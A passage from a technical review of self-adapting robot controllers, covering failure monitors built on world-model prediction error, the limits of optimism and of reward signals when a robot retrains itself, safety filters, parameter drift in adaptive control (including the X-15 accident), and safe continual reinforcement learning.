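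| 3° clockwise | 9 | −18 | 9 | 0 |

After a joint slips 3° clockwise, the model's predictions appear perfect even though the robot now misses its targets. A monitor that triggers only when prediction error rises would never detect the slip.

The term h(δ) can hide a weak motor in a similar way. A robot that moves less is easier to predict, so the model's ordinary errors shrink as the motor fails. Engineers can measure the bias on healthy runs and subtract it, which removes the first two terms but not h(δ).

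The remaining term comes from the fault itself. It always raises the total error, but it depends on the square of the fault's size, so a fault half as large contributes only a quarter as much. The total also includes noise from every latent dimension, although the fault affects only a few of them, and this makes the fault harder to detect. ACTUS's score includes only the directions that a fault could produce. Li and colleagues find that, when each measure is compared with its own noise, the total error responds to a small fault √(2‖δ‖²/D) times as strongly as the score does, where D is the number of latent dimensions. For a fault of ‖δ‖ = 0.5 and D = 200, this ratio is √(0.5/200) = 0.05, or one twentieth.

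The experimental results match the theory. Across 254 faults in three simulated tasks, the total error's AUROC on the weakest faults was between 0.44 and 0.60, which is about as good as guessing and sometimes slightly worse. The score's AUROC was up to 0.38 higher and was within 0.05 of the predicted value. This is strong evidence that total error is a poor detector of small actuation shifts. It is weaker evidence about socks or heavier loads, which the score isn't designed to detect.

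Better detection doesn't solve the problem of harmless alarms. TwoRoom was one of the three tasks, so a more sensitive detector there would find more faults that the planner could handle.

### Models that predict success for failures

A world model could also warn of a failure by predicting it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether released models can do this. They took successful demonstrations and altered the later actions, for example by releasing an object too early, then carried out the altered actions to see which failed.

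The models' predictions barely distinguished failed attempts from successful ones. Cosmos Policy, which also predicts how successful a sequence of actions will be, gave 484 failing sequences an average value of 0.601 and successful ones from the same starting points 0.603. On a real arm, Xu and colleagues adapted another model to the scene using successful demonstrations, then used it to predict the outcome of 71 failed attempts to move a cup. In 65 of them, the predicted images were closer to a success than to the recorded failure. In a later test with 15 failures, human raters judged eight of this model's predictions to be successes, while the image measure counted 13.

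The likely cause is training data that shows only one action in each situation, since a model can then predict the outcome from the situation and ignore the action. Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, adds altered demonstrations with their true outcomes to the training data. On the real arm, it reduced the number of failures that the model predicted would look like successes from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. In the main simulated tests, it raised the AUROC for distinguishing failures from successes from 0.495 to 0.743. However, the share of successes that the model wrongly predicted would fail also rose, from 31% to 38%. On a set of longer tasks, the method made almost no difference.

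These results concern predictions made before the robot acts, whereas prediction error is measured afterwards. An optimistic model may help a prediction-error monitor. If the model predicts that the gripper will hold the cup and the cup falls, the error is large, although the alarm comes too late to save the cup. A repaired model that correctly predicts that the cup will fall would produce a small error when it does. ANYmal's world model may be more like the repaired one, because DreamerV3 learns from a robot's own attempts, which usually include many falls. Prediction error becomes less useful for detecting failures as a world model learns to predict them, so the monitor should use the model's predictions instead.

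### Monitors that look for failure directly

Agia and colleagues built Sentinel to monitor the policy and the task rather than the accuracy of a world model. It is for policies that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans cover some of the same time steps, so Sentinel draws many samples of each plan and measures how much their distributions differ over those steps. If a policy switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, its plans will conflict. Sentinel adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful runs.

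A stalled robot produces consistent plans, so Sentinel has a second check. It sends a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, and uses the reply to check whether the robot is making progress. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply, which is fast enough for a stalled arm but too slow for a robot that is falling over.

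The two checks together detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. On tests where most failures were stalls or wrong placements, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures and the combination caught 93%. In 20 trials of a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in the ten successes. Unlike the image-based detectors, the consistency check raised no alarm in at least 85% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes.

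EgoOddball gives a reason to be careful with such figures. Robots usually stop when they succeed, while failed runs continue until the time limit, so a monitor has more time to raise an alarm during a failed run. Li, Fan and colleagues replaced the detectors with a clock that raised an alarm after a fixed number of steps. On Sentinel's published runs, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) was between 89% and 100%. On the real chair task, the clock scored 90% and the best monitor scored 95%, a difference of one run in 20.

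They then looked only at the simulated runs still going after a quarter of the time limit. Sentinel's consistency check scored between 49% and 63% on these runs, where elapsed time alone can score no better than 50%. The high detection rate therefore doesn't show that Sentinel gives early warning, and Agia and colleagues say that it detects failures as they occur rather than before.

Other monitors learn from examples of failure. *Foresight* feeds a world model's current and predicted latent states into a network that estimates whether the run will fail. Training requires only a label for whether each run succeeded, not the time at which it went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the policy's internal activity. On a real robot, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 13% false alarms, but the test included only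 eight successful attempts, so that rate represents one false alarm. Developers have to collect failures before they can train such a monitor, which is reasonable if the robot only drops cups but expensive if the robot is an ANYmal that falls.

### How to measure whether error predicts harm

Domberg and Schildbach write that a prediction error is not a direct measure of safety and does not necessarily mean that the robot is misbehaving. They suggest weighting errors by their consequences, since a car can easily correct an error in its forward position but a sideways error may put it into a wall. Agia and colleagues accept that their two kinds of failure may not cover everything and that their monitor, Sentinel, cannot guarantee that it will detect a failure.

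A failure monitor also does not detect faults that the controller can still handle, such as a slowly wearing motor. When Domberg and Schildbach moved the quadcopter's controller to the real machine, prediction errors helped them quickly find flipped coordinate axes and delayed sensor readings. An alarm about a fault that is harmless for the current task can still be useful if the response is an inspection instead of an emergency stop.

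Li, Fan and colleagues have come closest to measuring how well prediction error predicts failure. They trained five small networks on successful runs to predict a simulated arm's next movement, and summarised the z² errors over the last ten steps. They then tested whether adding this summary to information about the task, the elapsed time and the arm's motion improved predictions of which of 640 new runs would fail. It raised the AUROC by 0.0099 (95% interval 0.0009 to 0.0183), less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest increase that would matter in practice.

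This is the most direct evidence against treating error as a measure of danger, but it has limits. The networks predicted only the arm's own movement, so their error couldn't reflect a cup slipping from the gripper. The runs were also ordinary attempts at four tasks, without a weakened motor, and error may be much more informative after a real fault.

A better experiment would vary the fault and the difficulty separately. Engineers could run a simulated ANYmal thousands of times with its parameters frozen, weakening the leg by a random amount in some runs, changing only the colour of the floor in others, and changing nothing in the rest. Every run should last equally long, so that elapsed time alone doesn't help predict falls. After 5, 10 and 20 seconds, they would check whether the error so far predicts which of the robots still standing will fall in the next ten seconds. They would compare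 these predictions with ones based on elapsed time, on the robot's tilt and speed, and on a monitor trained on falls. They would also count how often the alarm goes off for a robot that never falls.

Stopping can make a robot fall, so acting on an alarm may not help even if the alarm predicts failure well. To measure whether it helps, the engineers would randomize whether the robot sits down or keeps walking at each alarm, then compare the damage in the two groups.

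## Does a falling prediction error mean the robot has improved?

The methods that change a robot's parameters also use prediction error after the alarm. AdaJEPA trains the world model to reduce it, and Domberg and Schildbach's program treats its return to normal as one sign that retraining has worked. Both assume that a robot acts better when its model's errors are smaller. This is often true, but the error covers only the actions the robot has taken, so it can fall to zero while a better action goes untried.

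### Two routes to a storeroom

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a storeroom by route A, which takes 60 seconds, or route B, which takes 80. Its planner always chooses A. One night, workers lay a cable cover across A, which slows the robot to 75 seconds. They also clear some crates from B, which now takes only 50. (These figures are invented.)

On the next trip, the model's prediction for A is wrong by 15 seconds. If each update halves the error, it falls to 7.5 seconds on the second trip and 0.03 seconds on the tenth.

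| | Model before the change | True time after the change | Model after ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60 s | 75 s | 75 s |
| Route B | 80 s | 50 s | 80 s |

The model now predicts A's travel time accurately, but the planner still prefers A to B. The robot loses 25 seconds on every trip, and no alarm goes off because its predictions are accurate. If the cable cover had slowed A further, to 85 seconds, the robot would have switched to B within a few trips and found that B was faster.

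The problem affects only options that the model underrates. If the model had wrongly predicted 40 seconds for B, the robot would have tried B and corrected the mistake.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved a general version of this result. Their learner repeatedly picks the model that best fits its data, then acts as that model recommends. They showed that it settles on a model that satisfies this condition:

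```
p̂(y | x, π(x)) = p(y | x, π(x))      for all states x and y
```

Here p is the true probability of moving from state x to state y, p̂ is the model's estimate, and π(x) is the action that the final policy takes in x. The condition does not limit the model's error for other actions. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that exploration stops as the estimates converge, so the learner can miss better policies. Control engineers call this the closed-loop identifiability problem.

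The same problem can let a weak motor go unnoticed. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes it for linear systems. Suppose a robot's next tilt is *a* times its present tilt plus *b* times the motor command, where *b* is the motor's strength, and the controller always sends a command of −2 times the tilt. The data then determine only *a* − 2*b*. If the true values are *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.5, the next tilt is 0.2 times the present one. A model with *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 1 makes the same predictions, although it puts the motor's strength at twice its true value.

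The usual remedy is to add small random signals to the commands (analysed in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, 2022). DreamerV3 does something similar by rewarding its actor for varying its actions. This is often not enough when rewards are rare, according to *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026). Small variations are also more useful for learning about the motor than about the routes, since a slight wobble in the steering will never take the robot down route B.

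### Accuracy and usefulness

Even a model's errors on actions the robot does take are an unreliable guide to how well the robot performs. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict accurately and then using it to earn reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but the researchers found no clear relation between accuracy and reward when they used data covering the whole range of states.

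They then took one good model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy improved slightly. The plans from the two models were similar except at one moment, when a small difference changed the outcome. Because they were searching for a bad model, the result shows that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them.

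Planning makes a model's errors more likely to cause bad choices, because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result and may find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes this danger and the opposite one, in which an agent's behaviour never exposes its model's errors. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch between prediction accuracy and task performance is often tolerable while a robot does one task in stable conditions, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

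A robot can also improve while its model gets worse. Zou and colleagues measured AdaJEPA's prediction error on recordings it never trained on. At the normal learning rate, adaptation raised success on four block shapes by 25.4 points but changed the one-step error on these recordings by only −2% to +4%. At four times that rate, the error rose by between 29% and 106%, yet success rose by 29.9 points. This is probably because AdaJEPA's shared shift redirects the planner without making the model more accurate in general.

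### Training the model to expect success

*A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* (Kumar and Becker, 1982) proposed a remedy for the two-route problem. Its learner favours models that fit the data and predict a high reward. Because the robot has no recent data about B, the learner favours a model in which B is fast, and the robot tries B. If B still takes 80 seconds, the robot loses five seconds and the new data correct the model.

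The bonus has to grow over time so that the robot keeps trying neglected options, but more slowly than the number of observations, so that the data eventually outweigh it. Kumar and Becker proved that the robot's long-run average performance then equals the best it could achieve knowing the true model.

In October 2026, Mete and colleagues applied the idea to test-time adaptation in OpTTA (Optimistic Test-Time Adaptation). OpTTA keeps AdaJEPA's loop and adds a second term to the training objective:

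```
L = L_pred + α · L_plan
```

L_pred is the prediction error on the robot's five most recent transitions. L_plan is the average predicted distance from the goal over the 200 candidate plans in the planner's last round of search. Training holds those plans fixed and adjusts the model to predict that they end closer to the goal. Without L_pred, which ties the model to what the robot observed, the model could predict progress that the plans would not produce. The program sets α so that L_plan has little influence at the start of a task and about as much as L_pred by the end.

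That schedule differs from Kumar and Becker's, in which the bonus loses weight relative to the data, and OpTTA starts afresh with every task. Their proof therefore doesn't cover OpTTA, and the evidence for it is experimental. In eight groups of tests with changed conditions, OpTTA raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's prediction-only updates. When the encoder could change too, the gains across seven groups were 13.5 and 7.5 points. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the eight groups. "Corrupted images" include blurred, darkened and shifted ones, and Reacher is a simulated arm that moves to a target.

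| Task and change | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, corrupted images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| PushT, new colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| PushObj, new shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Reacher, corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| TwoRoom, corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

The direction of the bias matters. In one PushT test, AdaJEPA succeeded 44.7% of the time and OpTTA 76.0%. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the second term, so that training made the model slightly pessimistic, the success rate fell to 32.7%.

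OpTTA solved more tasks than AdaJEPA, but its prediction error on the robot's own movements was not consistently lower, so a monitor that tracked only this error could not have identified the better method. On Reacher, OpTTA predicted better on a recorded path to the goal that the robot had never taken, as the theory of the two routes would suggest. On PushT, the two methods were about equal on such a path, so something else must explain OpTTA's gain there. One possible explanation is re-aiming, since the simplest way to bring 200 plans closer to the goal is to shift all their predictions toward it.

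TwoRoom is the exception. With corrupted images, the robot performed slightly worse with either kind of update than with none. With normal images, success fell from 93.6% to 93.2% for AdaJEPA and to 91.2% for OpTTA. Mete and colleagues don't know why. A robot in TwoRoom could not detect this damage, because a success rate of 57% on corrupted images looks unremarkable unless someone compares it with the frozen model's.

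### When the untried action is dangerous

Mete and colleagues tested OpTTA only in simulation, where a bad plan uses up one of 30 planning attempts. The effect of optimism on a robot that can break can only be inferred.

Suppose route B now has an open hatch in the floor. The robot has no data about the hatch, so an optimistic model makes B look attractive, as it would any neglected option. The robot gets the data that would correct the model only when it falls in. The planner's goal cost doesn't prevent this, because it measures only the distance to the goal.

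The theory doesn't cover this case either. Kumar and Becker's result concerns average cost over unlimited time, where any temporary loss is negligible. In their 2020 analysis, Mete and colleagues assume that the system can get from any state to any other in a finite time on average under every policy, but a wrecked robot can't return to a working state.

So the pessimism of an ordinary learner has some value, because it keeps the robot to actions whose results it has already learned. Domberg and Schildbach's inspection robot, which has to limp to a safe place without further damage, would probably benefit from this pessimism. Developers could also allow optimism only among actions they have checked, such as the two corridors but not the stairs. The robot would then miss any solution that nobody had thought to check, and finding such solutions is a large part of the argument for self-adaptation.

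### Progress scores from another network

OpTTA starts from a picture of the goal, and Domberg and Schildbach's robots measure a reward that people defined. When neither is available, the robot has to estimate its own success. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TT-VLA, which uses such an estimate to adapt vision-language-action (VLA) models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

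The progress signal comes from a second network, the Vision-Language-Action-Critic (VLAC), which its developers trained beforehand and which stays frozen. From the images so far and the instruction, VLAC estimates how much of the task is complete, as a number p between 0 and 1. The reward for each step is the change in that number:

```
rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁
```

Every eight steps, the program adjusts the policy to make actions that raised the estimate more likely and actions that lowered it less likely. Each new episode starts from the original policy. The program doesn't use a critic to estimate future rewards, because one episode provides too little data to train one.

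Liu and colleagues tested TT-VLA with four policies on 15 simulated pick-and-place tasks that differed from the training tasks. They ran each task 240 times. The table gives average success rates in percent, without and then with TT-VLA.

| Policy | Changed positions | Changed appearance | New objects or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 14.0 → 16.1 | 29.9 → 33.8 | 23.6 → 25.5 |
| OpenVLA | 36.4 → 39.8 | 39.8 → 41.9 | 38.6 → 41.5 |
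| OpenVLA-RL | 81.5 → 84.2 | 78.3 → 80.0 | 74.9 → 76.4 |
| TraceVLA | 26.9 → 29.0 | 59.5 → 60.3 | 45.1 → 46.8 |

The gains are small, and many of the single-task gains are within the noise for 240 runs. But success didn't fall on any task for any policy, which would be unlikely if TT-VLA had no effect. Liu and colleagues also report improvements on nine tasks with a real arm, with ten trials each. In one trial, the arm was carrying a banana to a plate and began to drift away. The progress estimate dropped, the policy changed, and the arm put the banana on the plate.

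Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so the total depends entirely on VLAC's estimates. If VLAC rates a banana held above the plate the same as a banana on the plate, TT-VLA will reinforce holding it there. TT-VLA also scores each action only by its immediate effect. In the researchers' tests, this worked slightly better than counting later rewards, but it would penalise a robot for moving an object away from the target to get around an obstacle.

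Liu and colleagues warn that imperfect reward signals "may lead to behaviors that deviate from intended task objectives". They recommend limits on the robot's actions, conservative updates, rules for ending an episode and continued human oversight.

### How every signal can settle on bad behaviour

A wrong reward is hard to detect from inside the training process. Take again the model car that measures its speed from its sock-covered wheels and learns to spin them on the spot. Domberg and Schildbach's stopping signals would then look like this:

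| Signal | Reading while the car spins its wheels |
|---|---|
| Reward | High and steady, because the wheels turn fast |
| Observation and reward errors | Low, because hardly anything changes |
| Dynamics loss | Low, for the same reason |
| Advantage magnitude | Small, because no other action earns more |
| Value loss | Steady, because future rewards are easy to estimate |

All the signals indicate that training has finished. Adding a camera to the world model's inputs wouldn't change this, because a wall that never moves is easy to predict. The camera would help only if the reward used its images.

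A proof in the TT-VLA paper shows that a small advantage doesn't necessarily mean the robot has little left to learn. Suppose a critic values each state at the progress still to be made, 1 − p, and doesn't discount future rewards. If a bad action lowers progress from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is −0.1, but the remaining progress rises by 0.1, so the advantage is zero. The same cancellation makes the advantage zero for a good action.

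Domberg and Schildbach wait for several signals to settle together, which protects well against faults that affect the signals separately but much less against faults they share. If each of five signals wrongly appeared settled 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five would do so together only about once in 3,000 checks. But the signals come from the same robot, the same recent data and mostly the same reward. If the reward is wrong in 5% of deployments, and training converges on it, all five signals will be misleading in about 5% of deployments. Adding a sixth signal from the same source would barely reduce that figure.

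The signals never settled in the failed ANYmal run, which shows that they can reveal unstable training, but not that they would catch training that is stable and heading toward the wrong result.

Another check is to compare the reward with its level before the fault, but a damaged robot may be unable to reach that level. Domberg and Schildbach's Walker and their car with socks both ended with slightly less reward than before. The stopping signals can't show whether that was the best each could do or whether it had stopped at the equivalent of route A.

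### Evidence from outside the training loop

Better evidence has to come from something not used in training. The easiest option is a held-out test, which checks the model on recordings kept out of training, but in Zou and colleagues' tests the error on such recordings didn't track success. The recordings also have to include the right actions. A hundred more trips along route A would confirm that the model is accurate on that route but wouldn't test its predictions for route B.

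A separate check on whether the robot has succeeded can reveal a wrong reward. For the car, this could be a light beam across the finish line, which would register no laps if the wheels spun in place. The check's results must not be used for training. VLAC is a separate network from the policy, but once the policy trains on its scores, a high score may mean only that the policy has learned to exploit VLAC's errors. A second network that uses the same camera could make many of the same errors.

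The most direct way to tell whether the robot has improved is to compare its performance with the new and old parameters. Engineers would alternate runs of the old and new controllers in the present conditions and score both with the separate judge. A comparison with the frozen model exposed the harm in TwoRoom.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. By a standard approximation, about 20 runs of each controller are enough to detect a rise in success from 40% to 80%. Detecting a drop from 61.0% to 57.6%, like AdaJEPA's in TwoRoom, takes about 3,300 of each. Mete and colleagues had 7,000 simulated episodes per method. Tests on a single robot could therefore confirm a large recovery in an afternoon, but they would probably miss a slight decline. If the fault is serious, each run of the old controller also risks another fall, so engineers may have to test that controller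 in a simulator.

Even this comparison can't show that the robot has found the best behaviour. The old and new versions of the delivery robot both take route A in 75 seconds, so the comparison would show no difference between them. Someone would still have to send the robot down route B to find out whether it is faster.

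## Can a robot stay safe while it retrains itself?

A robot that retrains itself has to keep working while its controller changes. It may damage itself by trying new actions. The controller and the learning program may drive each other into growing oscillations. The robot may forget an old skill or a safety limit, and faulty or falsified sensor readings may become training data. Each danger needs its own protection, because a program that blocks dangerous commands, for example, doesn't preserve old skills.

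### Mistakes made in order to learn

Domberg and Schildbach's model car took about 40,000 steps to adapt to the real track. At 20 steps a second, that is 33 minutes of driving while its policy kept changing. DreamerV3 normally trains on batches of 1,024 replayed steps, so with a train ratio of 16 it updates its networks once every 64 steps, or about 625 times over the whole run. Each version of the controller therefore drove for about three seconds, which is far too little time for anyone to test it.

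Domberg and Schildbach call unconstrained exploration "most often a dealbreaker" because the robot has to repeat its mistakes before it learns to avoid them. They suggest adding safe reinforcement learning, or a supervising model predictive controller that could in theory prevent the mistakes altogether, but they tested neither.

Safe reinforcement learning gives the robot a cost as well as a reward:

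```
Maximise    expected total reward
so that     expected total cost ≤ d
```

The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Because the limit applies to an average, d = 0.01 per run still allows one collision per hundred runs on average. The program also needs examples of collisions to estimate the cost. A Dreamer policy could get them from imagined runs, but after a shift the world model may be wrong about collisions in particular. For example, a model trained on a grippy floor will predict that the car with socks on its wheels stops in time.

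### Filters that block dangerous commands

A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motors. It passes safe commands through unchanged and either replaces a dangerous command with the nearest safe one or hands control to a simple backup controller. In principle, the policy can then explore freely, because the filter stops dangerous commands before they reach the motors.

For the model car, a filter might require enough room to brake:

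```
distance to wall ≥ v² / (2b)
```

Here v is the car's speed and b is how quickly it can slow down. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car is travelling at 3 metres per second and engineers have measured b as 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 0.75 metres to stop, so the filter starts braking at that distance.

If socks on the wheels halve the braking, the car needs 1.5 metres to stop. The filter still brakes only at 0.75 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at about 2.1 metres per second. The filter fails because its model of braking is wrong once the socks are on. A more elaborate filter that predicts danger with the robot's own world model has the same weakness at the moment when the prediction-error alarm goes off.

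Engineers can build in a margin, for example by assuming b is only 2. The filter then brakes at 2.25 metres, which allows for the socks but may make the car very slow on a narrow track. The filter could also estimate b during operation, as ACTUS estimates a motor's gain. Because overestimating b can cause a crash, while underestimating it only slows the car, it would be sensible to let the program lower b at once but raise it only after a test.

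Filters also affect what the robot learns. The world model has to train on the command that reached the motors, because otherwise every intervention would look like an actuation shift. The policy may also come to depend on the filter. If the filter always brakes in time, nothing in training pushes the policy to brake on its own unless the reward penalizes each intervention.

### How an adaptive controller becomes unstable

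A filter checks one command at a time, but a robot can also become unstable through many small changes that each look harmless. Control engineers have studied this since long before world models. Their adaptive controllers often use an update rule of this form:

```
θ ← θ − γ · w · e
```

The parameter θ might be a gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. The signal θ multiplies is w, the error is e, and the learning rate is γ. By the late 1970s, engineers had proved that several such controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that the proofs assumed too much knowledge of the machine. Every real machine has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, such as a slight flexing of a leg, and is subject to outside disturbances.

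Suppose electrical hum adds a ripple of the same frequency to both w and e. When the ripples rise and fall together, their product is positive at both the peaks and the troughs, so the updates keep pushing θ in one direction. If both ripples have an amplitude of 0.1 and γ is 0.01, θ changes by an average of 0.00005 per step. At 1,000 steps a second, θ moves by 3 every minute for as long as the hum lasts.

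If a controller's gain keeps growing, it eventually excites the machine's fast dynamics. At high frequencies, the machine lags so far behind its commands that each correction arrives after the error has reversed, and so adds to it. The resulting oscillation dies away if the gain is low but grows if it is high. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". When they published the work in a journal (Rohrs et al., 1985), the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

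A parameter can also drift when the robot moves too little to reveal the parameter's true value. Suppose a model predicts movement by multiplying the command by an estimate of the motor's strength, whose true value is 1. The robot is standing almost still, with a command of 0.01, and its sensor reads 0.02 too high. The measured movement is 0.03, so the update rule gradually raises the estimate to 3, where the prediction matches the measurement. When the robot sets off with a command of 1, the model predicts three times the actual movement.

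Engineers have three common remedies:

```
Dead zone    update only while |e| > e₀
Leakage      θ ← θ − γ · [w·e + σ·(θ − θ₀)]
Bounds       update, then move θ back inside [θ_min, θ_max]
```

Leakage pulls the parameter toward a trusted value, θ₀, which is 1 in this example. The table shows where the estimate ends up.

| Rule | Final estimate | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 3.00 | Fits the sensor's error |
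| Dead zone, e₀ = 0.05 | 1.00 | Ignores small faults |
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | 1.18 | Pulls correct estimates toward the old value too |
| Bounds, 0.3 to 1.2 | 1.20 | Someone must know the plausible range |

Leakage affects the estimate mainly when there is little evidence. If the motor fell to half strength while the robot was walking with a command of 1, the same leakage would shift the estimate by less than 0.001.

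Like a dead zone, Domberg and Schildbach's three-sigma rule starts updating the parameters only when the error rises above its ordinary level. A dead zone stops the updates as soon as the error is small again, whereas their program keeps training until all its signals settle, which gives the parameters more time to drift. AdaJEPA has no dead zone, but it resets after every task, which limits how far its parameters can drift.

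An ordinary dead zone works badly for something that vibrates, because the error passes through zero twice in every cycle. In *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) instead freeze the parameters while a running average of the squared vibration is below a limit. They tested this rule on a real beam fixed at one end. Without it, the controller suppressed the vibration at first but kept adapting, and its performance slowly got worse. With it, the parameters stayed within bounds and the vibration stayed suppressed.

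Good performance can hide drift for some time. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) compares four versions of an adaptive quadcopter autopilot in simulation and reports that all four followed the planned path about equally well, and better than a fixed autopilot. But in the version without a dead zone, the gains drifted and the quadcopter's pitch developed rapid oscillations.

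These remedies have some theory behind them. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that bounding the parameters keeps a system with one state variable under control for a defined class of unmodelled dynamics. The proof doesn't extend to a network with 12 million parameters, where nobody knows what range each one should stay in. Developers can more easily limit the network's output, for example by capping how far each command may differ from the old policy's.

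### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The controller made the accident worse but did not start it.

The plane's controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) explains that the controller monitored the plane for oscillations at the frequencies where instability was likely. It lowered the gains when it detected them and otherwise raised them, so the plane always flew close to the highest gain it could tolerate. Pilots generally rated this X-15 at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

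According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, a motor in a scientific experiment began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin. About half a minute later, it came out of the spin into an upside-down dive.

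Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could move. The plane broke up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control. They also conclude that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble.

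Engineers already knew that the MH-96 could oscillate near its maximum gain. NASA (2015) describes the oscillation as one of several faults that people had considered each harmless by itself. A self-adapting robot might have a similar combination of faults, so engineers should test how it adapts when sensors fail and operators are confused.

Dydek and colleagues argue that a modern adaptive controller would have completed all 200 or so X-15 flights safely. Their evidence is a simulation in which one control surface loses 80% of its effect. They chose that fault without flight recordings from the accident, and their simulation didn't reproduce every event, so the claim goes well beyond the evidence.

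NASA still chose an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket, but one that only adjusts the strength of a conventional fixed controller. NASA says it tested the controller in 2013 by flying an F/A-18 jet on more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

### Forgetting a safety limit

Retraining can remove a safe behavior without any oscillation. A car that has learned to keep away from walls may collect little data near them, and retraining to improve something else can change the parameters that produce this behavior.

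Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested eight learning methods on three simulated problems. In two, a running robot (a two-legged "cheetah" in one and a four-legged "ant" in the other) had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained legs. Each condition lasted a million steps. In the third, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a mug of coffee.

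The methods combine a few ideas. PPO is ordinary reinforcement learning and ignores the safety limit. CPO and CPPO-PID are safe methods that try to keep the expected cost below a limit. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old skills by adding a penalty to the training objective:

```
Penalty = (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²
```

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's value after an earlier task, and Fᵢ estimates how much that task depended on the parameter. The penalty acts like leakage, but it pulls harder on the parameters the earlier task depended on most. Coursey and colleagues' method, Safe EWC, adds this penalty to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

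The next table shows results for the cheetah and the arm. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of the performance gained by learning it. Cost is the number of steps above the speed limit for the cheetah and the degrees of mug tilt for the arm.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
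| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Coursey and colleagues see a fundamental tension between keeping safety limits and avoiding forgetting. CPO's results on the cheetah fit this view, since it cut the safety cost by 93% compared with PPO but forgot more than twice as much. However, CPPO-PID cut the cost almost as much and forgot no more than PPO. The clearer conflict on the cheetah is between safety and reward, which is unavoidable when the robot is rewarded for running fast.

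The arm is the harder case. No method in the table combined a high success rate with a low cost. CPPO-PID and Safe EWC forgot little, but that means little because they had hardly learned the tasks. Costs also varied widely across the five runs of each method. PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average, so small differences in cost are not meaningful.

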